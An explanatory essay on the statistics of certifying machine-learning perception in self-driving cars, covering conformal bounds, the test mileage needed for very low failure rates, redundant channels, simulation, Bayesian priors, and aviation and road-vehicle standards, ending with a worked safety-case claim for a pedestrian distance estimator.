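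The first episode also needs a margin already known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the car might use. In open air, a drone can start by keeping 8 metres away from the others' predicted paths, but a car on a narrow street might find no route with such a margin and so could not collect its first data. The method also repeats one manoeuvre around one predicted path, whereas a car in traffic rarely meets the same scene twice. It also assumes that people's reactions to a given policy stay the same between episodes. If pedestrians learn that a certain kind of car always stops for them, they may step out more often.

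The assumptions are easier to defend when engineers also control the other agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies a similar margin to teams of robots and derives the sensitivity from the robots' known software and limits on their physical errors. If no suitable new margin exists, the team returns to its initial safe one. In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, the margins covered unknown errors in lifting force, with a target of 90% coverage. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16 for the light drones, but only to 1.48 for the heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, so both margins were larger than necessary.

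*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes another approach, reweighting calibration examples to account for a policy that engineers choose using the same data. If a car chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, engineers can calculate how much more likely a recorded sequence of actions is under a new policy, without assuming a limit on how strongly people react. But the probability ratios for each action multiply over time. If each of 50 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the whole run gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such runs can dominate the calibration set. The new policy also cannot include actions that the old one never tried.

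Experiments with real, reacting agents would show how much these difficulties matter. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method in simulation, as did Cherenson and Panagou, while Binny and Dixit leave tests on physical robots to future work. Dixit and colleagues tested a four-legged robot under closed-loop shift in real rooms, but it moved only among chairs, which do not react to the robot.

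## Can such bounds meet the failure rates that safety requires?

Even if the calibration data are exchangeable with new data and the car's actions don't affect the data, the number of labelled examples limits how small a miss rate engineers can guarantee. A carmaker can feasibly guarantee a miss rate of 1% or 0.1%, but the rates that safety engineers require for severe failures are often millions of times smaller.

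### Sample sizes for small miss rates

For a target miss rate $\alpha$, a finite threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples, which is 999 for a rate of 0.1% and about a billion for a rate of $10^{-9}$. With only that many examples, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so a single mislabelled image can make every prediction interval far too wide.

The minimum also guarantees the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. With the largest of $n$ scores as the threshold, the binomial calculation for two-level guarantees puts the chance that the true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ at $(1-\alpha)^n$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 999$, that is 37%. Reducing it to 5% requires

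$$(1-\alpha)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

The same formula applies to tests of a finished system. A system that fails with probability $\alpha$ or more has at most a $(1-\alpha)^n$ chance of completing $n$ independent trials without a failure. About 3,000 failure-free trials are therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%, and about 3 billion are enough for $10^{-9}$. If one failure occurs, the number of trials required rises from about $3/\alpha$ to $4.7/\alpha$, and if two occur, it rises to $6.3/\alpha$. With no failures, raising the confidence to 99% takes about $4.6/\alpha$ trials, while showing a failure probability ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials.

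### Required rates and their units

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. They take the figure from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular and note that it excludes software faults. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They do not consider the requirement excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

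For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives US rates for 2013. The table shows how much failure-free evidence would be needed to support each figure in both sets with 95% confidence.

| Failure | Rate | Failure-free evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure, civil transport aircraft | $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours |
| Failure of a safety-critical processor, urban trains | $10^{-12}$ per hour | 3 trillion hours |
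| Software failure in a UK nuclear safety system, lowest rate that designers may assume | $10^{-4}$ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Death, human-driven vehicles | $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile | 275 million miles |
| Reported injury, human-driven vehicles | $7.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per mile | 3.9 million miles |

A conformal miss rate is usually a probability per prediction, so comparing it with these figures means converting them to the same unit. At 25 miles per hour, the average speed that Kalra and Paddock assume for test cars, the death rate for human driving is $1.09 \times 10^{-8} \times 25 = 2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. At ten frames a second, that is $7.6 \times 10^{-12}$ per frame. A miss rate of 0.1% per frame is more than 100 million times higher.

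Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do the same conversion for aircraft. For a system that receives $K$ inputs per unit of time, a failure probability $P$ over a flight of length $t$ requires a failure probability per input of

$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}.$$

With $P = 10^{-9}$, a ten-hour flight and ten inputs a second, $p$ is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

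Both conversions count every wrong output as a disaster, although most misses may do no harm. To close the gap for the car with this argument, engineers would have to show that fewer than one missed frame in 130 million leads to a death. Counting frames instead of miles doesn't reduce the driving required, because the $3/\alpha$ rule gives about 400 billion frames, which a camera records in 275 million miles.

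### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait for a single failure. A system that fails with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

A network can process recorded images much faster than a car encounters new ones, so computing time need not limit testing. Butler and Finelli show that accelerated testing can work for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. However, someone must also check whether each answer is correct, and testing a car's network first requires recording billions of independent situations.

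Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they found them. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

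Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing faults improves reliability more slowly over time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so failure-free miles with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

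Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from $t_0$ hours without a failure. Under their model, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer must see $10^9$ failure-free hours before expecting the system to have an even chance of lasting another $10^9$.

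Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free calculation to cars. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, with about 96 deaths expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileage estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial formula, and it matters little for the 8.8-billion-mile figure because the expected number of deaths is large enough.

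All three arguments assume that the failure rate is constant, that test conditions are representative of operation and that the software does not change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if a company's evidence would be insufficient even under ideal conditions, its claim is too optimistic.

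The arguments also concern evidence gathered before release. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 250 miles a day covers 275 million miles in 110 days, so a large operator can eventually measure its death rate, but only after its cars have driven those miles on public roads.

### Redundant channels

Engineers have long built reliable hardware from unreliable parts by running several copies and taking a majority vote. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on a given input with probability $p = 10^{-6}$. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about $3p^2$, or $3 \times 10^{-12}$. Three million failure-free trials would support the claimed failure rate for one version, but testing the joint failure rate directly would take a trillion.

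Butler and Finelli show how much this calculation depends on independence. At one input a second, the system failure probability is about $10^{-8}$ per hour if failures are independent, but could be anywhere between zero and about 1% if they are not. Separate power supplies and chassis give engineers a physical reason to expect hardware parts to fail independently, but this reason doesn't apply to programming errors, which come from human reasoning.

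Testing cannot easily establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in $10^5$ hours. Independent versions would then fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours, but suppose these actually do so once in $10^7$ hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

When failures are common enough to count, different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

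Littlewood and Strigini point out that versions can fail together even if their developers never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Let $h(X)$ be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input $X$. Two versions developed separately then both fail with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[h(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(h(X)).$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The actual share is $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or one in 10,000.

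For road images, the hard inputs might be pedestrians in low sun. Two networks trained on the same images also have the same gaps in their training data. A camera and a radar share fewer causes of failure, because radar does not need light. Experiments with separately written programs suggest that diversity reduces failures, but by much less than if the programs failed independently.

### Rare-event simulation

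A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each simulated case by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a crash happens when a normally distributed error exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%. If the simulator instead draws errors centred on six standard deviations and weights them to correct for the shift, about 700 runs give the same precision.

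However, the result is accurate only if the assumed distribution is. If the real errors have a standard deviation 10% larger than the simulated ones, the true crash probability is about 25 times higher. The 700 runs would not reveal this, because they all come from the same wrong distribution. Ordinary driving data can confirm the typical size of errors but contain almost no errors as large as six standard deviations. Engineers would have to justify that part of the distribution from physics or from very large amounts of real data. A simulator can still reveal failures for engineers to fix, even if its estimate of their frequency is wrong.

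### Prior evidence

Before releasing a car, designers analyse it, simulate it and test its parts, as well as recording how many miles it drives without a crash. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, combine these kinds of evidence using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution for the unknown death rate $X$, and with few or no deaths the result depends heavily on its shape. Zhao and colleagues require only one statement, that $X$ is at most some target $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and a lowest possible value for $X$. They then find the prior that agrees with these statements and gives the least confidence in the claim $X \leq p$. With no deaths, it puts probability $\theta$ at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. Reaching confidence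 $c$ then takes about

$$n = \frac{1}{p - \varepsilon} \ln \frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

miles.

Suppose a designer aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. A designer who is 90% sure, before testing, of having met this target needs 69 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A designer who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who is 50% sure needs almost the same number as theirs.

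A designer who starts out 95% sure that the death rate is at most one in 9 billion miles needs no test miles to reach 95% confidence. The conclusion can therefore depend mostly on the prior, which is a strong claim about so low a rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. But the prior must cover deaths from every cause, including those that occur because the subsystem fails to notice the danger.

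A record of past success gives only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A 90% prior that a new car meets the target would therefore require eight earlier cars already known to have met it.

In Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death during the test miles also raises the requirement for the designer who is 90% sure from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. They set the lowest possible death rate at $10^{-15}$ per mile. After a death, the least favourable prior places the designer's belief at that lowest rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against that belief.

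### Several layers of protection

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to apply the statistical bound only to a frequent, recoverable error and rely on other parts of the system to prevent the severe outcome. Littlewood and Strigini describe UK nuclear guidelines that take this approach. The guidelines do not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

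Suppose a car must react to ten pedestrians an hour, and its distance interval misses the true distance in 0.1% of these encounters. Engineers can establish this miss rate with several thousand recorded encounters. The car then has an average of one miss every 100 hours. To match human drivers' rate of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, no more than one miss in about 37,000 may lead to a death. Later frames, a radar that triggers the brakes or a low speed might prevent a death after a miss.

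Proving this by counting alone would be no easier. Showing that at most one miss in 37,000 is fatal would take about 110,000 misses without a death, and the car would have to drive for 11 million hours, or 275 million miles, to have that many.

Layers save effort when engineers can test them in other ways. They could switch off the distance estimator on a test track and check 3,000 times that the radar stops the car, or verify a simple brake controller by conventional methods. However, the distance estimator's real misses may happen in heavy rain, when the radar also performs worse, and tests on a dry track would not reveal this.

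### Aviation rules

Aviation regulators have traditionally not asked for a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance from the 1980s that omits numerical requirements for software errors because no available method could estimate such errors with enough confidence. Developers instead follow a more rigorous process for software whose failure would be more serious. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

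Neural networks do not fit the traditional certification process well. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of structural coverage, which checks that tests have exercised every part of a program. A single test input can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage reveals almost nothing.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on "learning assurance" for systems that assist people or work with them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its development data. Applicants would typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis. They must also test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and check that their data are complete,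 accurate and correctly labelled.

A conformal or binomial bound could form part of this evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use. The choice matters because general bounds from learning theory can be too loose to help, as the VC bound was for ImageNet. EASA's 2026 discussion paper also includes performance monitoring and evidence that the system works safely within its declared operational domain. A conformal bound also needs a test set that represents this domain.

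The guidance is not law, but EASA applies it to individual products through special conditions, and the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to an earlier version of it. EASA has also begun to write formal rules. The first of two planned stages opened for three months of public comment in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA's page for the consultation describes a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act.

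EASA and the FAA are both starting with less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The FAA works case by case, and an early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It has the low assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. These limits avoid the need to demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour for a network, which remains an unsolved problem.

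An industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to describe in detail how developers build and check a learned component, rather than one particular statistical method. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target for publication (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Such a standard is voluntary, but a regulator can accept it as a way to comply with binding rules.

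### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working camera system does not recognise an overturned lorry. Developers set a limit on acceptable risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of test hours without a hazardous event. They can derive such a target using the sample-size calculation above. They also have to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified, which a random sample of ordinary driving may not contain.

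ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the data life cycle, from requirements and collection to maintenance, and the argument that a component is safe enough for its intended conditions. UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product that covers its operating domain and the data behind its learned components, but it does not set one numerical failure rate for all products. Neither standard requires conformal prediction, and both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

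### A bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. For the pedestrian example, a claim about the distance estimator could read:

> On dry urban roads in daylight, the interval omits the true distance in at most 0.1% of pedestrian encounters, with 95% confidence.

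The claim specifies the operating domain, the confidence level and the unit, which is a whole encounter rather than a frame. Each score is the largest error in one encounter. With 10,000 calibration encounters from separate drives, the exact binomial calculation allows at most four misses. The threshold is therefore the 9,996th smallest score, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 9,991st.

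The evidence consists of the calibration scores, the method for choosing the encounters and the accuracy of the reference measurements. The safety case also has to list the assumptions behind the bound and explain how the carmaker will check them after release.

| Assumption | Evidence before release | Check in service |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration encounters represent operation | Random sampling from planned routes, speeds and weather | Compare current conditions with those in the calibration data |
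| Encounters are independent | One encounter per drive, from many drivers and places | Look for clusters of misses by place, date or vehicle |
| The network did not learn from the calibration data | Separate storage and a record of access | Calibrate again on new data after each retraining |
| The camera works as it did during calibration | Alignment and lens tests | Alignment checks at start-up and after repairs |
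| People react to the car as they did during calibration | Recordings with the planner and margins used in the released car | Compare reactions after each change to the planner |

The carmaker can also measure the miss rate itself on a sample of encounters for which it later obtains the true distance. If it checks 10,000 a month, a miss rate of 0.1% gives ten misses on average. If it investigated whenever it found 18 or more, it would have a false alarm in about 1.4% of months at that rate. If the miss rate doubled, the check would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change in any given month. Until it finds the cause, the carmaker could widen the intervals or restrict where the car drives.

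This claim supports only one branch of the safety case. Other branches must cover pedestrians the detector never finds, the braking system, and what happens after a miss. If the main claim is that the car kills fewer people than human drivers do, the case still needs evidence for the figure of one fatal miss in 37,000, which the calibration data do not provide.
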